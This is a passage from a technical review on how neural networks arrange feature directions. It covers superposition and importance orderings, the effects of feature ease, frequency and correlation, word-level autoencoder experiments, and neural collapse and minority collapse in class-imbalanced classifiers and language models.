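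If two features share a neuron and their connections to it have opposite signs, a ReLU readout can separate them whenever only one is active. The loss then doesn't push either feature to another neuron. With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, two features have the same strongest neuron at the start of training with probability $1/m$, and the signs are opposite half the time, so the expected number of such pairs is about $n^2/(4m)$. For 256 features and 1,024 neurons, that is about 16 pairs, even though giving each feature its own neuron would leave three quarters of the neurons unused. Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons roughly matched this estimate.

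These overlaps don't depend on importance as long as the features are never active together. When they are, the overlap adds to the loss. For two opposite, equally weighted features that are each active on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the loss from their being active together is about $p$ times the loss from dropping one. It is about a hundredth as large when $p$ is 1%, but substantial when $p$ is 30%. Training therefore pushes harder to separate frequent features, and leftover overlaps should be most common among rare ones. In a network with spare dimensions, this would look like an importance ordering, even though neither crowding nor the lowest-loss solution would produce one.

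Language models can also retain information about the order of training. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on six similar datasets, one after another. Each contained facts about different famous people, with random aliases in place of their names. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, could then tell aliases in the first dataset from those in the last with over 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes through all the data in mixed order, the accuracy was still about 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Probes did no better than guessing when the datasets were mixed from the beginning.

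This trace mainly reflects how recently the model saw the data. Training again on an earlier dataset moved that dataset's average activation to the most recent end of the sequence. The datasets were alike, so the trace isn't evidence of an importance ordering. The experiment also didn't measure how cleanly the model represented each alias. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the trace survives because nothing pushes gradient descent to remove distinctions that don't interfere with the task. Similarly, the opposite pairs of Lecomte et al. can persist, and the sixth feature can stay missing, because small changes don't lower the loss.

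### Easy features take up more of the activations

In a toy network that reconstructs its inputs, all features are equally hard to compute. Real networks also have to compute features that aren't directly in the input, which makes some slower to learn. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether this affects how strongly a network represents them.

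Their simplest network received 32 binary inputs and was trained to compute two features, each with its own output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The features were independent and equally common, and the network eventually computed both perfectly on new inputs. The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer they could predict from each feature's value.

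In the follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, but the variance due to that feature kept growing long afterwards, and grew most while the network was learning the hard feature. The easy feature's share of the activations therefore wasn't simply left over from the start of training.

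Lampinen and colleagues next reversed the learning order by training the network until it had mastered the hard feature before adding the easy one. This is close to the test of delaying a feature's appearance. The gap between the two features shrank, as we would expect if order matters, but the easy feature still accounted for more of the variance.

Part of the remaining gap arises because the network can compute the hard feature, whether a sum is odd, in several ways, each of which produces different intermediate patterns. The four relevant inputs have 16 possible combinations, so the researchers also measured how much variance all these combinations explained together. The easy feature still had a large advantage on this measure when the network learned both features at once, but the gap disappeared when it learned the hard feature first. In some of those cases, the hard feature's combinations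 explained slightly more variance. Learning order and the variety of possible representations together account for most of the difference.

Another experiment varied frequency as well as difficulty. The network had to report two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind present in 50% of examples and the other in 10%. It reported all four perfectly, but the rarer features explained less variance than the common ones of equal difficulty. Some of this difference comes from how variance is calculated. An on-off feature with frequency $p_i$ and direction $W_i$ adds variance of $|W_i|^2\,p_i(1-p_i)$. For vectors of equal length, this is $0.25|W_i|^2$ at a frequency of 50% and $0.09|W_i|^2$ at 10%, so the common feature accounts for 2.8 times as much variance even if the network represents both in the same way. Researchers would have to correct for this factor to show that frequency affects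 the directions or lengths of the vectors.

In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the order of the outputs had a similar effect. Lampinen and colleagues trained 128 transformers to read a string of letters and report eight features of it, one at a time, in an order that varied between models. In the last layer of the part that produced the answers, features reported earlier generally explained more variance. Output position had little effect in the part that read the letters. A feature's position in the output is unrelated to how much it contributes to the loss, so the earlier features explained more variance without being more important.

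Learning order doesn't always predict which feature takes up more variance. The researchers trained two kinds of image classifier to identify an object's colour, texture and shape. Both learned colour fastest and shape slowest. Convolutional networks without shortcut connections between layers represented colour most strongly, as in the earlier experiments, but residual networks, which have such connections, represented shape most strongly. The residual networks no longer favoured shape when the images contained three objects and the task included comparing them.

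The training method can also reverse the result. Training with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, gave hard features a slight advantage once training had fully converged. Easy features still dominated earlier in those runs, even after the network had learned the hard ones well. Deeper networks had larger gaps between easy and hard features, but the number of neurons per layer had little effect, so a shortage of dimensions is unlikely to explain the gap.

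### Ease is not the same as importance

In the experiment with one easy and one hard feature, both features had equal weight in the loss and occurred equally often, and a network could output both perfectly. They were therefore equally important by this report's definition. The difference in their variance reflected ease rather than importance, and learning order contributed to it.

Frequency and simplicity are harder to separate outside such experiments, because common patterns are often simple as well. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how models change during training, describes language models that first learn how common single words are, then pairs of words, then groups of three. *Position* points out that this apparent bias toward simple patterns may really be a bias toward frequent ones, because the simple patterns in natural data may happen to be the frequent ones.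 If so, when a language model more strongly represents a feature that is both frequent and easy to learn, either property could be the cause.

Complexity can also lower importance, depending on how we count features. In Huang and colleagues' theory, a complex task depends on many features that each contribute only a little to the target, so each has lower utility than the main feature of a simple task with the same frequency. If "the sum is odd" counts as one feature, it may be as important as the simple task's main feature, but if its 16 input combinations count as separate features, each would be less important. Researchers need to choose their list of features before they can say whether the order in which features are learned reflects ease or importance.

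More variance doesn't necessarily mean a cleaner representation either. Lampinen and colleagues' regression predicts activations from a feature's value, while the recovery score $R_i^2$ measures how well the activations predict that value. For example, suppose two independent features are each active half the time and have perpendicular vectors of lengths 3 and 1. The first accounts for 90% of the variance and the second for 10%, but both have capacity 1 and a linear decoder can recover both perfectly.

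The networks with an easy and a hard feature seem closer to this example than to one with crowded directions. The researchers changed the activations along the direction they had estimated for each feature. They could reverse the network's answer about one feature on every test input without changing its answer about the other, except with extremely large changes along the hard feature's direction. The hard feature accounted for less variance, but the network could still read it separately.

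A longer vector does help when something disturbs the activations. If we add noise with a variance of 0.25 along each direction in the example above, the best linear decoder recovers 90% of the first feature's variance and only 50% of the second's. In the trained network, a smaller change reversed the answer about the hard feature than about the easy one. Compression also affected the hard feature more. When the researchers kept only the two directions of greatest variance in the activations, the network's answers about the easy feature were still perfect, but its answers about the hard one were no better than guesses until they kept at least four directions.

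## Can correlations between features override importance?

The theory and toy experiments in earlier sections mostly used features that are active independently, but features of real text are not independent. For example, "December" and "Christmas" often appear on the same page, so seeing one is evidence for the other, and a readout can use that evidence. If feature $i$'s vector $W_i$ is shorter than 1, its own signal falls short of $x_i$ by $(1-|W_i|^2)\,x_i$, and interference from features that rise and fall with $x_i$ can make up the shortfall.

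Suppose two features with mean zero and variance one are both stored in one dimension as $W_1=W_2=1/\sqrt2$. The readout for each is their average, $(x_1+x_2)/2$. If their correlation is $r$, each readout recovers a fraction $(1+r)/2$ of its feature's variance, which is half when the features are uncorrelated, 90% when $r=0.8$, and all of it when they are identical. The geometry is the same in every case, with a cosine similarity of 1 and a capacity of ½ for each feature. So when features are correlated, how orthogonal they are doesn't determine how cleanly they can be recovered.

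Correlation can also reverse an importance ordering. For example, we can keep the linear network at one dimension and add a third feature with a loss weight of 1.5, uncorrelated with the other two, which have weights of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Storing only the third feature gives a loss of 2. Storing the sum of the other two gives a loss of 1.7, with 1.5 from the dropped feature and 0.1 from each of the others. The best solution therefore drops the most important feature and recovers 90% of the variance of the two less important ones. The third feature needs a weight above $1+r=1.8$ to displace them. For a group of $k$ features with weights of 1 and correlation $r$ between every pair, the threshold is $1+(k-1)r$, so twenty features with correlations of only 0.2 can outweigh a feature more than four times as important as any of them. This is consistent with the swap argument, which applies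 to features that are interchangeable apart from their weights.

### Orthogonal, side by side or merged

With a ReLU, the best way for two features to share a dimension depends on how often they are active together. The table gives the expected loss for two equally weighted features sharing one dimension with no offset. Each feature is active on 10% of inputs, with values uniform between 0 and 1.

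| Arrangement | Always active together | Independent | Never active together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature dropped | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Opposite directions, length 1 | 0.033 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Same direction, length $1/\sqrt2$ | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.033 |

When two features always appear together, representing them in opposite directions is no better than dropping one, because their signals cancel every time. Merging them into one direction gives a quarter of the loss. If a second dimension is available, placing the features at right angles reduces the loss to zero in every column.

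Elhage and colleagues found this pattern in trained networks. They made correlated sets, whose features were always active on the same inputs but with unrelated values, and anticorrelated sets, in which only one feature could be active at a time. With two pairs of features and two dimensions, the networks represented the members of an anticorrelated pair in opposite directions and the members of a correlated pair at right angles, so that the overlap in the correlated case was between features from different pairs.

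Three correlated pairs cannot all be at right angles in two dimensions, so the networks arranged the six features in a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. Pairs merged as features became active more often: none below a frequency of about 5%, one between 5% and 15%, and all three between roughly 25% and 50%. When a pair merges, the network represents only its principal component, the direction in which its two values vary most, which here is their sum. So the order for correlated features was at right angles if possible, then side by side, then merged.

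A larger network represented two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, with the features within each set nearly orthogonal. Twenty features in ten dimensions can have an average capacity of at most ½, but when only one set is active, its features hardly interfere with each other, so capacity overstates how much they interfere in use. These experiments did not vary importance, so they don't show how large a difference in importance would outweigh a correlation in a ReLU network.

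### Words as features

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, used words as features so that they could study realistic correlations without guessing what the features are. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words. Each input covered a block of 20 lines or paragraphs, with a 1 for every word that appeared in the block and a 0 for every other word. They trained the ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues on 1.6 million of these inputs. All words had the same loss weight, so differences in importance came from how often each word appeared.

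Prieto and colleagues distinguish two ways that a feature can be recoverable despite overlapping with others. A feature is in *linear superposition* if a linear decoder can recover at least a chosen share of its variance, and in *non-linear superposition* if only a non-linear decoder can. Two rare features in opposite directions are in non-linear superposition, because the readout needs the ReLU to remove the negative signal. Two strongly correlated features in the same direction are in linear superposition, because their overlap moves the readout toward the correct value. Prieto and colleagues call this kind of overlap constructive interference.

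In a model with 800 dimensions and a threshold of one half, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and another 4,073 were in non-linear superposition. The remaining 5,400 or so passed neither test. The frequent words overlap with others, but this doesn't contradict the claim that frequent features are the most orthogonal. The test for linear superposition measures linear readability and gives little information about angles. A word that is almost orthogonal to all others also passes, because the definition requires only a nonzero overlap with one other word. All 522 could even have been orthogonal to each other, since the model had 800 dimensions.

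The split could also arise if frequent and rare words had equally crowded directions, because a decoder can still recover frequent features better. Suppose interference adds noise with a variance of 0.05 to the readouts of two words with vectors of length 1. The best linear rescaling recovers 64% of the variance of a word found in 10% of inputs, but only 17% for a word found in 1%, so only the first passes the threshold. A ReLU with a negative offset can still make the rare word readable. The 522 words are therefore evidence that frequent words are easier to recover linearly, but they don't settle whether those words have less crowded directions.

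Prieto and colleagues found stronger evidence for constructive interference by comparing how well a model reconstructed words with and without their usual context. When they activated "Beatles" and the band members' surnames one at a time, with no other words, the model recovered almost nothing. On ordinary text, it recovered more than half of the variance of each word. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the validation inputs that contained it. When "Beatles" was absent, the offset and the ReLU stopped the same context from producing it falsely. These words were too rare to get nearly separate dimensions, but the model could reconstruct them with the help of words that often appeared alongside them.

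Constructive interference also allows shorter vectors, which matters when training includes weight decay, a penalty on squared length. If the network gives every stored word a vector of length about 1 and filters the interference, the squared lengths add up to about the number of stored words. If it projects the words onto their $m$ largest principal components, the squared lengths add up to $m$. For 10,000 words and 800 dimensions, the second solution has an average squared length of 0.08, so weight decay favours it. If the words were uncorrelated and had equal variance, it would recover only 8% of the variance on average, but when words are correlated, their neighbours can supply much of the rest. With independent features, by contrast, decay could erase rare ones, as we saw.

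Results from the trained models are consistent with this, although the evidence is mostly visual. In two-dimensional maps of the word vectors, words with related meanings formed clear clusters at 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay. A linear decoder could also recover more of the model's output when the blocks of text were longer. Longer blocks strengthen the shared structure, but they also activate more words at once. Elhage and colleagues found that more frequent activity alone leads to merging, so the experiment doesn't show which of these caused the change.

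A word can have a sensible position on such a map even if the model stores it poorly. Prieto and colleagues found clusters even among words with less than 30% of their variance recovered. The model had placed these words near related words but stored little that distinguished them from their neighbours.

### The months of the year

The features for months can change from overlapping to orthogonal as a network widens. In the Wikipedia text, January appears more often with December and February than with August. The month vectors formed a circle in calendar order when plotted along their two main directions of variation. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, no two months were orthogonal, yet a linear decoder recovered 98% of their variance. Two dimensions could hardly encode twelve separate on-off values that well, so the month vectors must also vary in dimensions that the plot of the circle doesn't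 show.

As the number of dimensions grew further, the overlaps between months disappeared. The first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, kept their ordered arrangement for longer. One caption in the paper's appendix gives the opposite order, but the main text has the months separating first. This looks like an ordering by importance, since the more frequent group reached right angles at a smaller width.

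A linear autoencoder shows why, because it stores principal components in order of variance. In one example, two groups of twelve words have a correlation of 0.3 between words in the same group and none between groups. Each word in group A has a variance of 0.1, and each word in the rarer group B has a variance of 0.03.

| Component | Variance | Dimensions used so far |
|---|---|---|
| What the words in A have in common | 0.43 | 1 |
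| What the words in B have in common | 0.129 | 2 |
| Eleven differences between words in A | 0.07 each | 13 |
| Eleven differences between words in B | 0.021 each | 24 |

With two dimensions, all words in a group share one direction, and each readout gives the group's average. With 13, the words in A are orthogonal, while those in B still share one direction. With 24, all the words are orthogonal. But if we raise the correlation within A to 0.8, the variance of each difference between its words falls to 0.02, and B, the rarer group, separates first. Frequency and correlation both affect the order, and the months and Roman numerals differ in both, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

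The circle may not depend on how frequent each month is. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word embeddings, vectors that simple models learn from which words occur near each other. In their theory, the overlap between two word vectors depends on how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict. They found that for months, this excess depends mainly on the interval between the two months, not on how common each one is. If July were twice as common but still appeared with other words in the same proportions, its place on the circle would not change. A reconstruction loss doesn't correct for frequency in this way, so the result may not fully apply to autoencoders.

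Karkada and colleagues also removed every sentence in which two months occurred together. With a moderate number of embedding dimensions, the circle remained, because many other words, such as seasonal ones, still depend on the time of year. So how often two features are active together is not always enough to predict their overlap. Ivanov and colleagues call overlap structural when it reflects a real relation between features, and incidental when the features are unrelated and rarely active together. Both kinds of overlap reduce capacity in the same way.

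Circles can also form without any correlation in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add whole numbers modulo 113, with each pair appearing only once. The vectors for the numbers formed circles because the network computed with their sines and cosines. Keeping only the directions for these values preserved 94% accuracy, and removing those directions reduced it to 3%. The useful features here are the sines and cosines. Someone who treated each number as a separate feature would find a lot of overlap between the vectors and might wrongly conclude that the network had too few dimensions to keep them apart.

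### Correlations remove the role of chance

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, measured how far correlations determine the geometry. They trained small networks to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in the input, after passing the evidence through a narrow layer. In one condition, the evidence for different classes was independent. In another, classes came in pairs that were active together. In a third, the classes lay on a ring, and neighbours tended to be active at the same time. The researchers trained ten networks per condition from different random starting points. They then computed the cosine similarities between class vectors in each network and correlated these similarities across every pair of networks.

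| Correlations in the data | 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 90 classes, 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Pairs | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Ring | 0.92 | 0.80 |

Without correlations, classes sat at arbitrary angles that changed from one network to the next. When classes were correlated in pairs, the two classes in each pair settled at right angles to each other, as in the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, but the rest of the arrangement was not fixed. When the correlations formed a ring, they fixed the order of all the classes. Within each condition, every class had the same role in the data, so differences in importance did not cause these arrangements.

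Correlations between features weaken two of the controls suggested earlier. If the same feature has the cleanest direction in every training run, we can't infer that it is important, because its correlations with other features could produce that result each time. Shuffling importance labels also isn't a fair comparison if frequent features tend to occur together, unless we swap labels only between features with similar correlations.

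### Weighting overlap by use

To take account of how often features are active together, Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure called *effective interference*. For directions of length one, it is

$$(\hat W_i\cdot\hat W_j)\;\mathbb{E}[x_i x_j],$$

which equals the overlap, times the probability that both features are active, times the average product of their values when they are. If that average is 1, an overlap of 0.5 between features that meet on 0.1% of inputs gives 0.0005. An overlap of 0.05 between features that meet on 5% of inputs gives 0.0025, five times as much.

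Total squared overlap between features and squared effective interference can move in opposite directions. Costa and Tolooshams trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. Over training, total squared overlap rose, while squared effective interference fell from its peak because directions that were often active together moved apart. The result also depended on the autoencoder's design. In a tightly constrained version, pairs with strong joint activity stayed close to right angles or had negative overlap. When the researchers allowed offsets or separate reading and writing directions, some of these pairs had clearly positive overlap.

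Effective interference doesn't measure how cleanly features are represented, though. Costa and Tolooshams point out that its sign shows only whether two contributions reinforce or cancel each other in the reconstruction, not whether the error goes up or down. Cases where only one of the two features is active also add nothing to it, although a positive overlap can then produce a false reading of the other. And it has the same value for both features in a pair, so it doesn't show which one the interference degrades more.

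### What an importance ordering can still mean

Recovered variance remains the most meaningful of the measures introduced at the start when features are correlated. Capacity can be interpreted as the squared correlation between a feature and its readout only when features are uncorrelated. Shi and colleagues stress that the error of a linear readout depends on how the features overlap, how they vary together, and the readout itself. Recovered variance reflects all three, as long as the researcher measures it on realistic inputs and states the decoder.

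A decoder's accuracy can overstate how well a network represents a feature. If feature 2 has a correlation of 0.8 with feature 1, a decoder can recover 64% of feature 2's variance from feature 1 alone, even when feature 2 has no vector. A better test measures how much more accurately a feature can be predicted from the activations than from the values of the other features. A simpler check is to read the feature in isolation, as Prieto and colleagues did with "Beatles", although a one-word text is unlike anything in training.

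A feature's importance also has to be adjusted for how well other features predict it. When the best linear decoder can estimate feature 2 from feature 1, dropping feature 2 adds 0.36 to the loss instead of 1. A common but predictable word can therefore matter less to the loss than a rarer word that nothing else predicts. Among features that are equally predictable from the rest, those with larger loss weights or higher frequencies may still have more of their variance recovered, or get their own directions at a smaller width. When features differ in their correlations, neither frequency nor loss weight is enough to predict which ones will be represented cleanly.

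## Do classifiers give common classes better-separated directions?

Studying image classifiers avoids much of the trouble with correlations. Each image in a standard dataset belongs to exactly one class, so no two classes occur together, and a class's frequency is its share of the training images. Researchers can make a class rarer by deleting some of its images.

A classifier with $n$ classes turns an image into an activation vector $h$ of $m$ numbers and gives class $i$ the score $W_i \cdot h$, where $W_i$ is the *classifier vector* of class $i$. The *class mean* $\mu_i$ is the average activation vector over that class's training images. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the same vector wrote a feature and read it back. A classifier has separate vectors for these, $\mu_i$ and $W_i$, and a common class can have a better-separated classifier vector but a worse-separated mean.

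### Equal classes settle at equal angles

Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class, with probabilities proportional to $e^{W_i \cdot h}$. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho studied networks that continue training after they classify every training image correctly. They reported that the activations for each class shrink towards the class mean. If all classes have the same number of images, the class means, measured from their overall average, also end up with equal lengths and equal angles between them, and each classifier vector points the same way as its class mean. They called this *neural collapse*.

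The $n$ vectors are separated by equal angles that are as wide as possible, with a cosine of $-1/(n-1)$. The angle is 120 degrees for three classes and 96.4 degrees for ten. The vectors form an equiangular tight frame in $n-1$ dimensions. Angles above 90 degrees are useful here because the classes never occur together, so a negative overlap only lowers the score of a wrong class.

The collapse is often incomplete. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that the variance within classes is about $10^{-4}$ of the variance between classes on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but exceeds it on a subset of ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. Theories that treat a class as a single point therefore describe easy tasks better than hard ones.

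### Rare classes can merge

Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, studied what happens when some classes have more training images than others. Their layer-peeled model keeps only the last layer of the network. They reason that a large enough network can produce almost any activations, so they treat each training image's activation vector as a free variable. The model also limits the average squared length of the activation vectors and of the classifier vectors.

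Fang and colleagues proved that when all classes have equally many images, the lowest-loss solution is neural collapse. They then gave some classes $R$ times as many images as the others and solved the model numerically. As $R$ increased, the classifier vectors of the rare classes turned towards each other, and at some finite $R$ they became identical. They call this *minority collapse*. A network in this state gives all the rare classes the same probability, whatever the image. Their proof of minority collapse covers only the limit of infinite $R$.

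They tested the prediction with two kinds of image network, VGG and ResNet, on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each. They kept all the training images for three, five or seven of the classes (6,000 per class in FashionMNIST and 5,000 in CIFAR-10) and deleted most images from the rest. The rare classes' vectors merged once the imbalance was large enough, but sometimes it had to be extreme. For a ResNet-18 with seven common classes, the ratio of images per common class to images per rare class had to reach 3,000 on FashionMNIST, which leaves two images per rare class, and 5,000 on CIFAR-10, which leaves one. Stronger weight decay made the vectors merge at a lower ratio.

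Fang and colleagues also repeated the rare images during training, which widened the angles between the rare classes' vectors. In the layer-peeled model, showing each rare image $R$ times makes all the angles equal. The widening is good evidence that the loss causes the ordering, since repeating an image changes little except how much it counts. Repetition also improved accuracy on the rare classes. On FashionMNIST, with six images per rare class and 6,000 per common class, this accuracy ranged from 5.5% to 34% across six set-ups without repetition, and from 8% to 57% with the best repetition rate. The best rate was never the full 1,000 that would balance the classes, so equal angles did not give the best accuracy on new images.

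The exact threshold came from Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*. Instead of limiting the lengths, they added a penalty to the average loss over all $N$ training images:

$$\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\sum_i |W_i|^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\sum_{\text{images}} |h|^2 .$$

Hong and Ling proved that, with two class sizes, the rare classes merge once each has fewer than $N^2\lambda_W\lambda_H$ images. In one test they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five common and five rare classes, 100 images per rare class and $\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H} = 0.005$. The formula predicts that the rare classes merge when the common classes reach 300 images each, and the experiment matched this prediction. So a ratio of three can be enough if the penalty is strong, while Fang and colleagues' networks sometimes needed a ratio in the thousands.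 However, Hong and Ling penalised the last layer's activations directly, unlike in ordinary training.

### Orthogonal classes with different lengths

The threshold is easiest to derive for squared error, which trains the network to score the correct class 1 and every other class 0. *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2023) solves this case for any set of class sizes, with the same penalty and no offsets. If there are at least as many dimensions as classes, the class means are all orthogonal to each other, and so are the classifier vectors.

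Because nothing overlaps, we can work out each class separately. Suppose that class $i$ has $N_i$ images and a score of $c$ on them, so $|W_i||\mu_i| = c$. The penalty counts $|W_i|^2$ once but $|\mu_i|^2$ once per image. It is smallest when $|W_i|^2\lambda_W = N_i|\mu_i|^2\lambda_H$, and then equals $c\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H N_i}$. The class's part of the total loss is therefore

$$\frac{N_i}{2N}(1-c)^2 + c\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H N_i}\,, \qquad\text{lowest at}\qquad c = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{N^2\lambda_W\lambda_H}{N_i}} .$$

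If the right-hand side is negative, the best score is zero and both vectors are zero. This happens when the class has fewer than $N^2\lambda_W\lambda_H$ images, the same threshold as before. If the threshold is 25 images, a class with 2,500 images gets a score of 0.9, a class with 100 gets 0.5, and a class with 25 or fewer gets zero. A class's contribution to the error grows in proportion to its size, but the penalty for representing it grows only with the square root of its size.

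Here the classes are ordered by importance without any interference between them. Every class that the network represents has a capacity of 1, and the common classes differ only in having longer classifier vectors, shorter class means and more accurate scores. This resembles the earlier calculation, in which weight decay erased a rare feature that had a space to itself. Dang and colleagues tested the geometry on a subset of CIFAR-10 with between 100 and 500 images per class. After 12,000 passes through the data, their measures of distance from the predicted arrangement were at most 0.05.

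### Unequal angles

Cross-entropy without restrictions on the activations gives unequal angles. Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, solved the limit in which the penalty on lengths goes to zero. Up to an overall scale, the scores are then

$$W_i \cdot \mu_j = \begin{cases} 1 - 1/n & \text{if } i = j,\\ -1/n & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The scores do not depend on class size. The correct class beats every other class by the same margin, whether it is common or rare. The vectors that produce these scores do depend on class size, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues call their arrangement *simplex-encoded-labels interpolation*, or SELI. If half the classes are common and half are rare, and $s = \sqrt{(R+1)/2}$, the cosines between classifier vectors are

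$$\text{common: } \frac{s - 2\sqrt R}{s + (n-2)\sqrt R}, \qquad \text{rare: } \frac{s-2}{s+n-2}.$$

Similar formulas give the angles between class means. The table shows the results for ten classes.

| Imbalance ratio $R$ | Classifier vectors, common | Classifier vectors, rare | Class means, common | Class means, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4° | 96.4° | 96.4° | 96.4° |
| 10 | 98.3° | 88.1° | 94.0° | 100.8° |
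| 100 | 98.5° | 70.2° | 93.6° | 103.2° |
| 1,000 | 98.5° | 47.9° | 93.6° | 104.1° |

Common classes have better-separated classifier vectors than rare classes, but their class means are closer together. Because the scores are equal, the network has to place the means of two rare classes further apart to get the same margin from classifier vectors that are closer together. In SELI, the distance between two common classes' classifier vectors is $R^{1/4}$ times the distance between two rare classes' vectors, and the distance between their means is $R^{-1/4}$ times that for rare classes. With $R = 100$, these factors are 3.2 and 0.32.

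So under SELI, rare classes are represented more cleanly than common ones, if "cleaner" means better separated in the activations themselves. Random noise in the activations would confuse two common classes more easily than two rare ones. But a network won't necessarily recognise new images of rare classes better, because the theory describes training images, and new images may not land near the class mean.

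Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks on CIFAR-10, MNIST and FashionMNIST, with class imbalance ratios up to 100. The networks' geometry was consistently closer to SELI than to equal angles. The match to SELI was worse at high ratios, and worse for class means than for classifier vectors, so the evidence for the reversed ordering of the means is weaker.

A third geometry appears if activations cannot be negative, as after a ReLU. Two vectors without negative entries cannot be more than 90 degrees apart. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2024) proves that under cross-entropy all the class means are then orthogonal, whatever the class sizes. The classifier vectors can still have negative entries, and the angles between them are larger for common classes than for rare ones.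 The next table compares the three results for five common and five rare classes, with $R = 100$ and a penalty close to zero.

| Assumptions | Angle between common classifier vectors | Angle between rare classifier vectors | Length, common relative to rare | Distance, common relative to rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, no offsets | 90° | 90° | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Cross-entropy, non-negative activations | 99.8° | 75.0° | 2.5 | 3.2 |
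| Cross-entropy, unrestricted activations | 98.5° | 70.2° | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The three sets of assumptions lead to different conclusions about angles and lengths but the same conclusion about distances within each group. Part of the difference comes from the choice of origin. Under cross-entropy, adding the same vector to every classifier vector changes all the scores for an image by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. It changes the angles between the classifier vectors but not the distances. If we take the orthogonal vectors in the first row and subtract their average, we get the angles in the second row. Distance is therefore a safer measure of separation than cosine similarity for classifiers trained with cross-entropy.

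### Does the ordering last?

With a fixed penalty, more training doesn't remove the ordering, because the lowest-loss solution is unequal. A head start is also an unlikely explanation. Hong and Ling show that when activations are free and there are more dimensions than classes, every local minimum is a global minimum. This model therefore has no worse local minimum where training could get stuck, unlike the toy networks that got stuck in a pentagon. Real networks may have such minima, since their activations are not free.

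Weakening the penalty makes the scores more equal. Hong and Ling let the number of images grow while keeping $R$ and $N\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$ fixed, and proved that the scores approach the symmetric pattern at a rate of $1/\log N$. This is slow, since going from a thousand images to a million only halves $1/\log N$. Their formulas for the classifier vectors and class means still contain the class sizes and give the SELI angles when the scores are symmetric, so their statement that these vectors return to equal angles doesn't follow.

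Whether the directions stay unequal depends on how the model penalizes activations. Hong and Ling, like Thrampoulidis and colleagues, penalize the activations of every image, so for a class mean of the same length, the penalty is a hundred times larger if the class has a hundred times as many images. The layer-peeled model averages within each class first. If we loosen its limits on length indefinitely, class size no longer affects the best solution, and the angles are equal again. A real network has no explicit penalty of either kind, and it uses the same weights for all images, so we can't tell from the theory alone which version is closer. The experiments with ResNet and VGG favour the per-image version, at least for the 350 passes through the data that Thrampoulidis and colleagues used.

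Without a penalty, the vectors grow indefinitely, so only their directions can converge. Thrampoulidis and colleagues conjecture that these directions approach SELI. In their free-activation model with four classes, the distance to SELI was still falling after 100,000 passes through the data, and it fell more slowly at higher imbalance ratios. Training could therefore end well before a network reaches the predicted geometry.

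More recent work also finds differences late in training. *How Label Imbalance Shapes Geometry* (2026) studies classifiers that can give an image several labels. When the researchers made class sizes unequal only among images with one label, the classifier vectors stayed further from the symmetric arrangement than with balanced classes, and the gap grew with the imbalance. Dividing each vector by the square root of its class count removed much of the difference. This changes only the vectors' lengths, so most of the effect in those networks was probably in the lengths. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) gives a similar summary, in which activations still collapse to their class means but the lengths and directions of the vectors depend on class size.

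### Predicting the next token

A language model is also a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary (words or pieces of words), and some tokens are far more common than others. *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (2024) makes this comparison. Each token has a classifier vector, and its class mean is the average activation over contexts in which that token comes next. One might then expect the classifier vectors of rare tokens to be crowded together, or even to merge.

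The comparison is loose because a context often has several possible next tokens. In *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, Thrampoulidis (2024) treats training as fitting a separate distribution over next tokens for each context. In linear models with fixed context vectors, and under conditions that allow the lowest possible loss, gradient descent makes the difference between two tokens' scores equal to the logarithm of their odds. If "tea" follows a context four times as often as "coffee", their scores differ by $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. This difference doesn't depend on how common the tokens are overall. Two contexts that both sometimes precede "tea" also need different activations if their other continuations differ, which works against the activations for one token collapsing to a single point.

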